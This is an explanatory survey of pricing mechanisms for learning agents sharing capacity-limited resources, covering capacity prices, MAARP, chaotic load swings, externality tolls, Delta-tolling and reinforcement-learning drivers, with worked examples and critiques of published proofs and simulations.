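Tampubolon and colleagues give a shorter proof. They drop the third part of the energy, show that the price stays bounded, and apply the running-total lemma. This leaves only one price distance to cancel, so β = 1 is enough. The factor of 2 in the earlier theorem therefore comes from the method of proof, and a designer need not treat it as a rule for how agents should respond to prices.

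### Which equilibrium the prices select

The proof measures distance from a particular equilibrium, but shared capacity limits usually allow many. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a state within capacity in which no agent can gain by switching to another choice that also keeps the load within capacity. On the two-user link from the previous section, every split that adds up to 10 qualifies, because both users want more but neither can take more without exceeding the limit. Splits of 9 and 1 and of 3 and 7 are both equilibria, though the users' total utility is 13.2 in the first and 33.8 in the second.

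A variational equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium in which all agents face the same price for the same resource. Only the split of 3 and 7 qualifies, because both users then value their last unit at 2. At a split of 9 and 1, the first user values its last unit at 0.67 and the second at 14, so no single price could keep both where they are. A resource that broadcasts one price to everybody can therefore settle only at a variational equilibrium, or close to one given the leak.

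Common prices can rule out very bad outcomes. In the capacity-limited Braess network of Correa and colleagues, they can't sustain the equilibrium that leaves half the drivers on a bypass that takes 29. The price of the first limited link would have to be at least 27.5 to keep the bypass drivers off it, but at any price above 0.5 the shortcut drivers would switch to the fixed-delay link beside it. The only variational equilibrium sends half the drivers along each of the two ordinary routes, where the trip takes 1.5. The follow-up paper of Tampubolon and Boche cites a general result that a variational equilibrium can be efficient in games where other generalised equilibria are arbitrarily inefficient.

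### From average overload to settled play

The bound on average overload does not show that the agents' actions ever converge, so Tampubolon and Boche designed a second version for that purpose in 2020, called mirror ascent augmented resource pricing (MAARP). The price rule is nearly the same, with β = 1 and a price step equal to the agent step. Both steps now shrink from round to round, and the leak shrinks with the square of the step. They presented the leak as a penalty on high prices, borrowed from the augmented Lagrangian in optimisation theory.

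The paper's main theorem covers agents whose step size in round n is proportional to n^(-p), with p above 1/2 and at most 1. If the game is strictly monotone, the agents' actual choices converge to the unique variational equilibrium with probability one. The steps must add up to infinity, or agents that start far away might never reach the equilibrium, and this requires p to be at most 1. The squares of the steps must have a finite sum so that the noise eventually dies out, and this requires p to be above 1/2. For smaller p, the paper has a theorem only about the agents' average choice and leaves open whether their actual choices converge.

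The proof has two steps. First, play must come back arbitrarily close to equilibrium again and again, because otherwise the energy would fall without limit. But the energy is a distance, so it cannot fall below zero. Second, the energy converges, and since it keeps returning close to zero, its limit must be zero.

The first step wrongly assumes that any distance from equilibrium, in choices or in prices, produces a pull back towards it. When the agents are at their equilibrium choices and only the prices are wrong, there is no such pull because the price terms cancel, as a calculation in the congestion-game paper by Tampubolon and colleagues shows. The theorem may well still be true, since wrong prices soon push the agents off their equilibrium choices and the pull then returns, but the printed argument does not prove it. The bounds on average overload are unaffected because they need only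 the weaker form of monotonicity.

Tampubolon and Boche compared MAARP with two other methods in simulations where agents divided tasks among resources. The standard primal-dual method, which is MAARP without the leak, left more overload than MAARP. Asymmetric projection left the least overload of the three but raised the agents' average losses. Its price update also needs the loads of two consecutive rounds, so a resource cannot compute its new price while the agents are still updating their choices. The simulations covered only one family of games with quadratic costs, which is too narrow a test to rank the three methods.

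In the same simulations, MAARP worked better with Hedge agents than with agents that take a plain gradient step and then move to the nearest allowed choice. The theory predicts this when there are many options, because the noise term in the bound grows in proportion to the number of options for gradient agents, but roughly with the logarithm of that number for Hedge agents.

### Agents that see only their payoffs

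All three mechanisms assume that agents can estimate their gradients, but many agents have only bandit feedback. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies agents that observe only their own cost and the amount by which each resource is over or under its limit. The price follows the same rule with a leak. A coordinator can broadcast the price, or each agent can compute it from the announced overloads.

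The agents estimate their gradients by experiment. Suppose an agent plans to use 5 units. It tries 5.1 in one round at a cost of 3.0, and 4.9 in another at a cost of 2.8. Each time, it multiplies the cost by its deviation from the plan and divides by the variance of the deviations, here 0.01. This gives estimates of 30 and −28. Their average is 1, the correct slope, but each estimate alone is far off. If the agent can also measure the cost of the plan itself, 2.9, and subtracts it first, both estimates are exactly 1. The second method is much less noisy, but the extra measurement requires every agent to play its unperturbed plan as well.

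Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's result requires linear limits and a strongly monotone game, in which the pull towards equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Even under these conditions, nothing directly pulls the prices back towards equilibrium, which they identify as the main challenge. They address it with the leak, which pulls on the prices directly but also moves the resting point slightly away from the true equilibrium. Their leak fades so slowly that its total over all rounds is infinite, whereas the total leak in MAARP is finite. This slow fading lets the agents follow the resting point as it drifts towards the true equilibrium.

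The table gives the resulting rates, leaving out an arbitrarily small loss in the exponents for games with shared limits. The rates for games without shared limits come from earlier work that the paper cites.

| Game | Measurements per round | Squared distance to equilibrium after t rounds | Increase in rounds needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shared limits | One | t^(-1/4) | 256 times |
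| With shared limits | Two | t^(-1/2) | 16 times |
| Without shared limits | One | t^(-1/2) | 16 times |
| Without shared limits | Two | t^(-1) | 4 times |

If the equilibrium lies strictly inside each agent's own range of choices, the exponents for games with shared limits improve to −4/15 and −4/7. Agents with exact gradients and no shared limits can approach equilibrium exponentially fast. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour think their rates could be tightened because one estimate in the proof is loose. Their theorem shows that payoff information is enough for convergence, but the current rates give little reason to expect convergence within a practical time when agents get one measurement per round.

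### What an average can hide

In the two-road table, the narrow road is over capacity in seven of the fourteen rounds, by as much as 30%. Its cumulative overload after round 14 is nevertheless zero. The measure adds up load minus capacity first and only then replaces a negative total with zero, so the spare room in rounds 9 to 14 cancels the earlier overload. (Spare room on one resource does not cancel overload on another, because each has its own sum.)

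This is reasonable for a resource with a buffer, such as a data link that can queue packets. For such a link, the running-total lemma implies more than Tampubolon and colleagues claim. Summing the single-round inequality from any starting round, not just the first, gives the same upper bound. A long quiet period therefore doesn't allow an unlimited burst later, and the backlog in the buffer obeys the same √T bound as the cumulative overload. The link still needs a buffer large enough to hold that backlog.

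A power line or a memory limit needs a bound on the overload in each round, because spare capacity overnight does not help a street cable whose fuse blew in the evening. None of the three pricing theorems gives such a bound for a finite number of rounds. If MAARP's convergence theorem holds, the overload in each round eventually vanishes, but the theorem gives no time by which it falls below a given level.

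A similar problem is that the guarantee for average choices doesn't cover the actual load, which is what a cable carries. In simulations by Tampubolon and Boche, the agents' average choice came within capacity much faster than their actual choices did. Tampubolon and Boche note in their 2019 paper that the guarantee would apply to actual loads if agents were willing to play their historical average, but a self-interested agent has no evident reason to do so. The bounds also hold only in expectation over the noise, so a single run may do worse. Tampubolon and Boche leave open whether the bounds hold with high probability, and whether they still hold if agents update at different times or the resources' estimates of how fast the agents learn are wrong.

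A different kind of price can keep every round within capacity. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, add to each agent's payoff a small weight times the logarithm of the remaining capacity. This acts like a price equal to the weight divided by the remaining capacity, which rises without limit as the resource fills. On the two-user link, a weight of 0.2 would give a load of 9.90 at a price of 2.02, leaving about 1% of the capacity unused as a safety margin. In a test with five agents routing traffic over a network with two capped links, the load stayed within both caps throughout.

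The requirements are stricter than for the capacity price. The game must have a potential, and the agents must start with spare capacity on every resource and know their gradients exactly. They must also take smaller steps as capacity runs out, and smaller still when there are more agents. The guarantee fails if some agents take larger steps than this, and self-interest alone doesn't prevent them from doing so. To come within ε of an equilibrium in at least one round, the method needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without shared limits.

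None of the pricing theorems guarantees that the agents end up better off. Tampubolon and colleagues also acknowledge that their mechanism may not be budget-balanced, so the agents' payments need not match what the operator pays out. In the two-road example with a capacity of 0.6, the price lowers the average travel cost from 1 to 0.76, but 60% of the drivers pay 0.4 each, which averages 0.24 across all drivers. The average cost including payments is still 1, so the drivers gain nothing unless the operator returns the money to them.

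## When pricing makes the load swing

A price meant to relieve overload can also cause it. If agents are very sensitive to price, they may all leave an expensive resource at once and overload a cheap one, which then becomes expensive, so they move back. Tampubolon and Boche describe this in a thought experiment. They conclude that stronger control does not always help, and that agents should keep some freedom to follow their own interests.

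### Two equal resources

Suppose agents have 10 units of work to place on two resources, each with capacity 5. A resource's price is its current overload, or zero if it has room. The resources are otherwise identical, and agents respond only to the latest prices. They follow a logit rule, the formula behind Hedge, so a resource's share of the work is proportional to exp(−β × price). If s is the share on the first resource, its price minus the other one's price is always 10(s − 0.5). The next share is therefore

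next s = 1 / (1 + exp(10β(s − 0.5))).

An even split is an equilibrium for every β. The table shows the load on the first resource when it starts with 6 units.

| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Long run | 5.0 | 1.4 and 8.6 in turn | 0.1 and 9.9 in turn |

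With β = 1, nearly all the work soon switches from one resource to the other every round. If agents ignored the price, they would split evenly and overload neither resource, so the price causes all of this overload.

Near the even split, the logit curve has a slope of 1/4, so a small error e in the share becomes −2.5βe in the next round. The error changes sign each round and shrinks only if β is below 0.4. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proved that below this threshold every starting point leads to equilibrium, while above it almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle.

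The threshold falls as the system grows, as the safe price step does on the two-user link. With a hundred times the work and capacity, it would be 0.004. If the price is instead based on overload as a fraction of capacity, the threshold is 2 at any size.

In such a cycle, one of the two resources carries almost double its capacity in every round. This barely affects the average overload from the previous section, because each resource's spare capacity in one round cancels its overload in the next.

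### Learners that take large steps

Agents that run Hedge add each round's costs to their scores instead of reacting only to the latest prices. This makes them steadier, but they can still swing. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population of such agents choosing between two routes whose costs are proportional to their loads. The game has no prices, but the cost of congestion has a similar effect, and a charge proportional to the latest load would make costs rise more steeply with load.

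If the slopes of the two cost functions add up to 1, each round multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by 1 − a·b(1 − b), where a is the total demand multiplied by the agent step and b is the share of agents on the first route in equilibrium. For equal routes this factor is 1 − a/4, whereas for the agents without memory it was −a/4 (with a = 10β). Memory therefore doubles the value of a above which small deviations grow, from 4 to 8.

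Chotibut and colleagues proved that with equal routes, all mixed starting points lead to equilibrium when a is at most 8, and almost all lead to a two-round cycle when a is higher. For example, with 12 units of demand and an agent step of 1, 93% of the traffic is on one route in one round and on the other in the next. The average cost is then 74% above the minimum. As a grows, the average cost approaches twice the minimum, the maximum for any split. The price of anarchy in this game is 1, so analyzing only the equilibria would not reveal this extra cost.

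Unequal routes can behave less predictably. An equilibrium split of 70 to 30 becomes unstable when a exceeds about 9.5. In simulations, as a increases further, the load first alternates between two levels, then cycles through four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues proved that every unequal pair of routes becomes Li–Yorke chaotic once a is large enough. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again.

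The earlier two-player result mentioned in the first section comes from *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017), and *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) extended the finding to congestion games with two agents and two options in general. Later work relaxed other assumptions:

- Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, found the same instability in a much larger class of mirror-descent rules. They also showed that a stable equilibrium and chaos can exist in the same game, so a calm system might become chaotic after a large enough disturbance.
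- Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, allowed agents to have different learning steps and different initial beliefs. Chaos still occurs if learning is fast enough. In their simulations, chaotic play was sometimes less costly than a regular cycle.

In all these games, the average load over time still converges to its equilibrium value, but this helps little when a resource cannot store the excess. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) proved in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* that when average play converges in this way, the long-run average of any convex cost is at least its value at equilibrium. Overload in a single round, counted as zero when the load is within capacity, is convex in the load. Swings can therefore raise average overload above its equilibrium value but cannot bring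 it below that value.

It is hard to say how often real agents are above the threshold. Bielawski and colleagues (2022) note that experiments with people often find strong responses to past payoffs, with estimates sometimes in double digits. Those estimates depend on the payoff units, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold of 8. Software agents could take larger or smaller steps than people, and agents that share a language model may react in unison.

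### Swings in a simulated pricing mechanism

Tampubolon and Boche simulated their mechanism for 500 rounds with 20 agents that divided tasks among five resources. The agents had quadratic costs and noisy feedback. Each agent added a total of 4 units of load, so demand was 80, equal to the combined capacity of the five resources at 16 each. Only a perfectly even load fits within these limits. No allocation leaves room on every resource, so the strict feasibility that their theorem assumes does not hold. The bound probably still holds, because with linear limits like these, equilibrium prices exist as long as some allocation fits. But the test is harsh, since any room on one resource means an equal amount of overload elsewhere.

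Without a price, overload was very large. The agents' behaviour stabilised with β = 1 or β = 2, and became what Tampubolon and Boche call chaotic with β = 3 or β = 4. Average overload was lowest at β = 2, which they take as confirmation of the value in their theorem. However, testing four positive values in one game is weak evidence that β = 2 is the best choice.

They also varied the leak, with an agent step of about 0.022. With no leak, the average overload oscillated heavily and was still high at the end. Leaks of 0.0005 and 0.005 worked best. A leak of 0.025 gave the highest final overload, as expected, because a leak leaves excess load behind.

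The agent step also worked best in a middle range. Steps of 0.045 and 0.45 caused strong oscillations, while a step of 0.0022 reduced the average overload only slowly. The amount of noise made little difference. Each comparison seems to rest on a single run, and "chaotic" here describes how the curves look rather than the result of a mathematical test like the one in the routing papers.

### When no allocation fits

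Tampubolon and colleagues simulated routing to test the effect of a price step that differs from the agent step. They generated a random network of 15 nodes, in which each possible one-way link existed with probability one half. Ten agents each sent 20 units per round for 1,000 rounds, choosing among at most ten routes. Every link had a capacity of 14, so an agent that used only one route would overload it. The agent step was 0.0032, and the price step was either the same, ten times as large or a tenth as large.

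All three price steps reduced overload well below its level without a price. The largest step reduced it fastest and furthest but caused slightly more delay than the others. Tampubolon and colleagues do not mention swings, but their largest price step was only 0.032. Some prices settled at a constant positive level, which means the charge had to stay in place to keep the load within capacity.

Tampubolon and colleagues then lowered every capacity to 11. Pricing still reduced overload, but delay rose considerably. In this run, mentioned in the previous section, some prices rose linearly and came to outweigh delay in the agents' scores, so agents chose cheap routes over fast ones. Tampubolon and colleagues suspect that no allocation fitted within the new limits.

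Without a leak, a price rises each round by ζ times the overload, so the rate of increase also shows how large the overload is. In the earlier case, the wide road has a capacity of 0.3 and the narrow one 0.6, and traffic exceeds their combined capacity by 0.1. Drivers respond to the difference between the two prices, so they shift until both prices rise equally fast. Each road is then overloaded by 0.05, and drivers pay more every round while both overloads persist.

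To stop the climb, an operator would have to add 0.1 of capacity or turn away a tenth of the traffic. A price could turn that traffic away if drivers could stay at home. But in both simulations agents had to place all their demand somewhere, so even a very high price could only move load around.

A price that climbs in a straight line does not prove that no allocation fits, because prices also rise while agents are still learning to respond to them. If some allocation fits, the rise should eventually slow down. However, a leak makes the price level off at ζ × overload / η even when no allocation fits. In the routing simulation, the leak was only 0.00001, so levelling off would have taken on the order of 100,000 rounds. A larger leak would have made the price level off sooner, hiding the warning sign.

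Tampubolon and colleagues also suggest that cumulative overload might still grow more slowly than the number of rounds in this situation. This is impossible if no allocation fits within the capacities, because the average of all the allocations used so far is itself a possible allocation and must exceed some capacity by at least a fixed amount.

### Damping the swings

Smaller agent steps are the remedy with the strongest proof. In the game of Chotibut and colleagues, play converges to the equilibrium from every mixed starting point if the routes are equal and a is at most 8. But a resource cannot set the agents' steps, and the safe step becomes smaller as demand grows. Steps that shrink over time may also take long to help. With 800 units of demand and a step of 1/√t in round t, a does not fall to 8 until round 10,000. If demand grows in proportion to √t, a never falls.

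Small steps guarantee low average overload under the pricing mechanism, but they do not rule out swings. MAARP's convergence theorem would rule out lasting swings, but its proof has the gap described in the previous section.

A resource does control its own price step. In the fourteen-round table for the two-road example, β and ζ were both 1 and there was no leak. A linear approximation around the equilibrium shows that small swings die out only if β × ζ is less than the rate at which the narrow road's delay rises with its load, which is 1 in this example. Delay damps the swing because it responds to load immediately, but the price reflects past overload and keeps pushing drivers away after the road has room again. In the table, β × ζ is exactly 1, so the two effects cancel and the swing persists. Halving ζ would make each swing about a third as large as the one before. This calculation applies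 only to small swings in this example. For a mismatched price step in a larger network, the only evidence is the routing simulation, in which a smaller step worked but took longer to reduce overload.

The leak matters most for resources whose own cost doesn't rise with load. If total demand is 1 and a share x of the agents use such a resource, the same approximation shows that small swings die out only if the leak exceeds γ × β × ζ × x(1 − x). When ζ = γ, this threshold is of order γ², and so is the smallest leak that the 2019 theorem allows. The theorem proves that such a leak is enough to bound average overload, but the evidence that it also calms the swings of a whole population comes only from the simulation.

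In the 2022 model of Bielawski and colleagues, agents discount their old scores by a fraction σ each round. With equal routes, the stability threshold for a is 4(2 − σ), so agents that forget faster become unstable at lower values of a. Once they are unstable, however, forgetting can replace chaos with a regular two-round cycle.

Averaging can apply to prices or to choices. In the first example, with β = 1, suppose each new price is the mean of the old price and the current overload. A small price error is then multiplied by −0.75 each round instead of −2.5, so the swing dies out. But the agents in that example have no memory. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) studied Hedge learners who also respond to a running estimate of the risk on one route. The estimate rises with load and gives older loads less and less weight, much like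 a leaky price. Their computations still produced cycles and chaos, in some cases alongside a stable equilibrium. Smoothing a signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the load will settle if the agents also accumulate past costs.

Tampubolon and Boche suggest that agents play the average of their past choices. Agents lack an incentive to do this, and the guarantee is only for averages of choices that agents actually played. If they played the averages instead, the loads, costs and prices would be different, and the guarantee would need a new proof.

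Staggered updates work because they keep agents from all reacting at once. If a random half of the agents in the first example reconsider in each round, the load on the first resource with β = 1 goes from 6 to 4.3, 5.5, 4.7 and 5.2, and settles at 5. If only a tenth reconsider, the threshold for β rises from 0.4 to 7.6. These figures apply to agents without memory on two equal resources. The bounds on average overload do not cover staggered updates, and neither pricing simulation tested them.

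## Tolls that aim at the lowest total cost

An externality toll aims at the lowest total cost by charging each agent for the extra cost that one more unit of use imposes on everyone else. A capacity price steers the load towards a limit, but a load within the limit can still cost the agents more in total than necessary.

### Deriving the toll

Suppose x drivers use a road and each has a delay of ℓ(x). Their total cost is x · ℓ(x). If the load rises slightly, this total rises at the rate

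ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x),

where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the delay function. The first term is the newcomers' own delay, which they take into account anyway. The second is the delay they add for the x drivers already on the road. The externality toll makes them pay for that too:

toll = x · ℓ′(x).

In the two-road example, the narrow road's delay has a slope of 1, so its toll equals its load. The wide road's delay has a slope of 0, so it needs no toll. At the even split, the toll is 0.5, which makes delay plus toll equal on both roads and lowers the total delay from 1 to 0.75. As with the capacity price, the drivers gain nothing unless the operator returns the money.

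The toll works in any road network because it makes selfish drivers jointly minimise the total cost. Without a toll, they minimise Rosenthal's potential. With very many small drivers, a road's part of the potential is the area under its cost curve up to the current load. The toll changes the curve from ℓ(x) to ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), and the area under the new curve is x · ℓ(x), the road's total cost. Every switch that lowers a driver's own cost, toll included, therefore lowers the total cost. In the four-driver example from the first section, each driver on the narrow road would pay 1 for every other driver there. A third driver would face a delay of 3 and a toll of 2, for a total of 5, compared with 4 on the wide road, so the best split becomes stable.

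A fixed toll can be wrong if demand changes. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) describes a designer who expects only a quarter of the usual traffic on the two roads and sets the narrow road's toll at 0.25. If all the usual traffic arrives, drivers use the narrow road until x + 0.25 = 1, so its load is 0.75 and the total cost is 0.81. A fixed toll of 0.5 would be right at any level of demand on these two roads, but some other networks have no such toll. *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) adds a second destination, which drivers can reach in half an hour on the wide road. The best toll is then 0.25 if fewer than a quarter of the drivers are going to the first destination, and 0.5 if more than half are.

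### Adjusting the toll while drivers learn

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, let each road move its toll part of the way towards the externality it has just observed:

new toll = (1 − ρ) × old toll + ρ × x · ℓ′(x)

The toll step ρ is between 0 and 1. The table shows the two-road example with ρ = 0.25, assuming drivers reach equilibrium before each update.

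| Update | Toll | Load on narrow road | Average travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.754 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 |

Each update multiplies the toll's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2ρ, which is one half here. With ρ = 1, the toll would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. All drivers would take the narrow road in one round and the wide road in the next, and every trip would last an hour. When delay rises more steeply with traffic, ρ must be smaller. For example, if the narrow road's delay is x⁴, the best toll is 0.8 and the factor is 1 − 5ρ, so the toll settles only if ρ is below 0.4.

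Real learners take time to reach equilibrium, so Maheshwari and colleagues make the toll change more slowly than the drivers' choices. Both step sizes shrink over the rounds, but the toll's shrinks faster. In round k, for example, the drivers' step could be k^(-0.6) and the toll's k^(-0.9). Eventually the toll is almost constant on the drivers' timescale, so they stay close to the equilibrium for its current value. The proof can therefore analyze changes in the toll and in the drivers' choices separately, and it covers any learning rule that would reach equilibrium under a fixed toll.

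In the two-road example, the toll can settle even without this separation. If the drivers run Hedge with an agent step of 1 and the road updates its toll every round with ρ = 0.25, small swings shrink by about a fifth per round in a linear approximation around the optimum. With the same drivers, the capacity price in the earlier fourteen-round table kept swinging. The toll settles because its update rule discards a fraction ρ of the old toll each round, as a price leak does. Unlike the leak in a capacity price, this leaves no excess load, because the externality replaces the discarded part.

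In *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier version of the scheme on parallel roads where drivers arrive and leave at random. They proved that loads and tolls eventually stay near the optimum.

### Why every resting point is optimal

The 2025 scheme can come to rest only at the lowest total cost, for the following reasons.

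1. If the drivers have stopped switching, they are in equilibrium, so nobody can lower the sum of their own delay and toll by changing routes.
2. If the toll has stopped moving, it equals the externality at the current load.
3. Each driver is therefore comparing routes by delay plus externality, which is the rate at which total cost rises with load. Since no driver can gain by switching, no small shift of traffic can lower the total cost.
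4. If the total cost is convex, a state that no small shift can improve is the cheapest one.

In a network, the externality of a route is the sum of the externalities of its roads. Each road can therefore compute its own toll from its own load, as long as its delay function is known (the next section covers unknown delay functions).

Proving that the tolls reach this resting point is harder. For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove it only if the tolls start near their best values and traffic starts near the matching equilibrium. They track the squared distance of the tolls from their best values. On balance, higher tolls reduce load, and a lower load means a smaller externality, so a toll that is too high moves towards a lower target. To add up these effects across roads, they weight each road by how sharply its externality responds to load. When the delay function is curved, this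 response varies with load, and the weights are right only near the optimum. They also assume that every cheapest route carries some traffic at the optimum, so that loads respond smoothly to small toll changes.

This is a limit of the proof, and the paper gives no example of tolls that fail to converge from further away. If every delay rises linearly with load, the weights are the same at every load and the argument works from any starting tolls. The theorem requires shrinking steps and delays that strictly increase with load, so it does not cover the two-road table, where the wide road's delay is constant. For a class of games with quadratic costs, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point if the agents affect each other symmetrically and not too strongly.

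Many other adaptive schemes use gradients, estimating how a small change in the tolls would affect the total cost and moving the tolls in the direction that lowers it. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads where this fails. Each road's delay equals its load, so an even split is best, with an average cost of 0.5, and any pair of equal tolls produces that split. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, all drivers take the cheaper road and the average cost is 1. A small change in either toll makes no driver switch roads, so the gradient is zero and the tolls stop changing, which leaves the average cost at twice the minimum.

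The externality toll keeps changing in this situation. Suppose the toll is 1.5 on the empty road and 0 on the full one. Their externalities are 0 and 1, so with ρ = 0.25 the tolls become 1.125 and 0.25. The gap is now below 1, so some drivers return to the empty road. Each later update halves the gap, and both tolls approach 0.5. The example matters mainly for schemes that start with badly chosen tolls or take very large steps, because a gradient update that starts with a gap below 1 also reaches the optimum here.

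### A capacity price on the same two roads

If the narrow road has a capacity K below 1, its capacity price settles at 1 − K, and the average travel cost is 0.75 + (K − 0.5)².

| Capacity of narrow road | Capacity price | Average travel cost | Overload with the externality toll instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

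At a capacity of 0.5, the two charges are identical. At 0.8, the capacity price is too low to keep enough drivers off the narrow road, and at 0.3 it keeps too many off. The efficiency of a capacity price therefore depends on the capacity chosen. But if 0.3 is a physical limit, the externality toll is unsuitable because it leaves the road with two thirds more traffic than it can carry.

A designer could declare the capacity to be the load that minimizes average travel time, but would first have to work out that load, which can change. In the two-destination example of Sharon and colleagues, the load is 0.25 when few drivers are going to the first destination and 0.5 when most are. If only a tenth of drivers are going there and the declared capacity stays at 0.5, the average trip takes 0.50 hours when it could take 0.44.

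A road with a tight physical limit can charge both an externality toll and a capacity price. If the capacity is 0.4, holding the load at that limit takes a total charge of 0.6. The externality toll at that load is 0.4, and the capacity price adds the other 0.2. The average travel cost is then 0.76, the lowest possible within the limit. If the capacity were 0.8, the capacity price would fall to zero and the externality toll alone would hold the load at 0.5.

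### Delta-tolling

The rule that Sharon and colleagues proposed, Delta-tolling, estimates the externality from travel times alone. It relies on a standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which a road's travel time is

ℓ(x) = T + a · x^b.

Here T is the travel time on the empty road, a depends on the road's length and capacity, and b is usually 4. Multiplying the slope by the load gives

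x · ℓ′(x) = b · a · x^b = b × (ℓ(x) − T).

The externality is therefore b times the time drivers lose to congestion, and a road can measure it without counting cars. At each update, the toll moves a fraction ρ of the way towards this value, as in the scheme of Maheshwari and colleagues.

Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017) prove in *Network-Wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that if the tolls stop changing, traffic is optimal and stays optimal. Their proof assumes constant demand, drivers who reach equilibrium between updates, and the same exponent b on every road. They do not prove that the tolls will stop changing, but the tolls did stop changing in their first simulator.

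That simulator recalculates the equilibrium after every toll update, as if each update were a new day. The second simulator follows traffic over a few hours. Queues can spill back from one road onto another, and drivers reconsider their route at every intersection. Sharon and colleagues tested both on a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76 road links, and on a model of downtown Austin, Texas, with 1,247. The table shows average travel times in minutes when the best of four multipliers replaces b.

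| Simulator | City | No tolls | Delta-tolling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily equilibrium | Sioux Falls | 20.74 | 19.95 | 3.8% |
| Daily equilibrium | Austin | 21.92 | 21.78 | 0.6% |
| Moving queues | Sioux Falls | 24.74 | 19.92 | 19.5% |
| Moving queues | Austin | 20.67 | 15.64 | 24.3% |

In the daily simulator, Delta-tolling reached the calculated optimal travel times after 11 updates in Sioux Falls and 27 in Austin. The gains in this simulator were small because selfish routing was already close to optimal. Sharon and colleagues attribute the larger gains in the second simulator to its hard capacity limits, because tolls that prevent a queue also prevent it from blocking other roads. In the text, they report travel time reductions of 24% and 32% for the second simulator, but they calculated these by dividing the time saved by the travel time with tolls instead of the travel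 time without them.

The toll step, ρ, mattered more than the multiplier. In the second simulator, ρ worked best at about 0.0001, while values near 1 made the tolls swing and left drivers worse off than with no tolls. The runs lasted two or three hours, so if the simulator updated the tolls every few seconds, a step of 0.0001 would have moved them less than halfway to their targets by the end. The gains may therefore come from tolls well below the full externality.

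### Drivers who learn their routes by trial

Sharon and colleagues gave their simulated drivers current travel times and tolls. *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) studies drivers who know only the travel times and tolls of their own past trips. Each driver uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, to estimate the cost of each route, which is its travel time plus its toll. The driver usually takes the route with the lowest estimate but sometimes picks one at random. After the trip, the driver's navigation device calculates the toll from the travel time, using the same formula as Delta-tolling. The driver then moves the estimate for that route towards the cost of the trip.

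Charging after the trip makes drivers pay for the congestion they actually caused. Suppose ten drivers share the two roads, and the narrow road carries 6, 10 and 5 of them in three successive rounds. Tolls based on the previous round would be 0, 6 and 10, so each driver on the narrow road would pay 10 in the third round, even though traffic would be at its best split. Tolls set after each trip would be 6, 10 and 5.

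Ramos and colleagues simulated 15 road networks for 10,000 rounds each and compared the final travel times with the known minimum. On their scale, 100% means the average travel time equals the minimum, and 90% means it is 10% longer. Drivers averaged 99.8% with tolls and 90.7% without them. A method that rewards each driver according to their effect on the whole network's travel time reached 99.7%, but it needs an authority that can observe the whole network.

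Most of the 9-point average gain comes from artificial networks built around Braess's paradox, where selfish routing is especially inefficient. In one of these, tolls raised the result from 67% to 100%. The gains were much smaller on the three networks modelled on real places.

| Network | Drivers | Without tolls | With tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 104,694 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 65,576 | 96.1% | 98.4% |
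| Sioux Falls | 360,600 | 98.7% | 99.5% |

Ramos and colleagues also present a proof that the drivers converge to the optimum, but it has a gap because it relies on every driver trying every route infinitely often. In nearly all the simulations, however, the chance of a random choice in round t was 0.999^t, and these chances add up to only 999 over unlimited rounds. Each driver therefore stops experimenting after a finite number of trials and could be left with a wrong estimate. This did little harm in the simulated networks.

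### Tolls set by learned controllers

Delta-tolling reacts to delay that has already built up, whereas a controller trained on traffic patterns could raise a toll before the rush arrives. In *Dynamic Electronic Toll Collection via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Chen and An (2019) divided a model of Singapore's road network into districts and trained a neural network to set the tolls in each one. The controllers share data on the number of vehicles on each road and where those vehicles are heading, and are rewarded for the number of vehicles that reach their destinations. The simulated drivers do not learn, and choose routes by a fixed logit rule based on travel time and toll.

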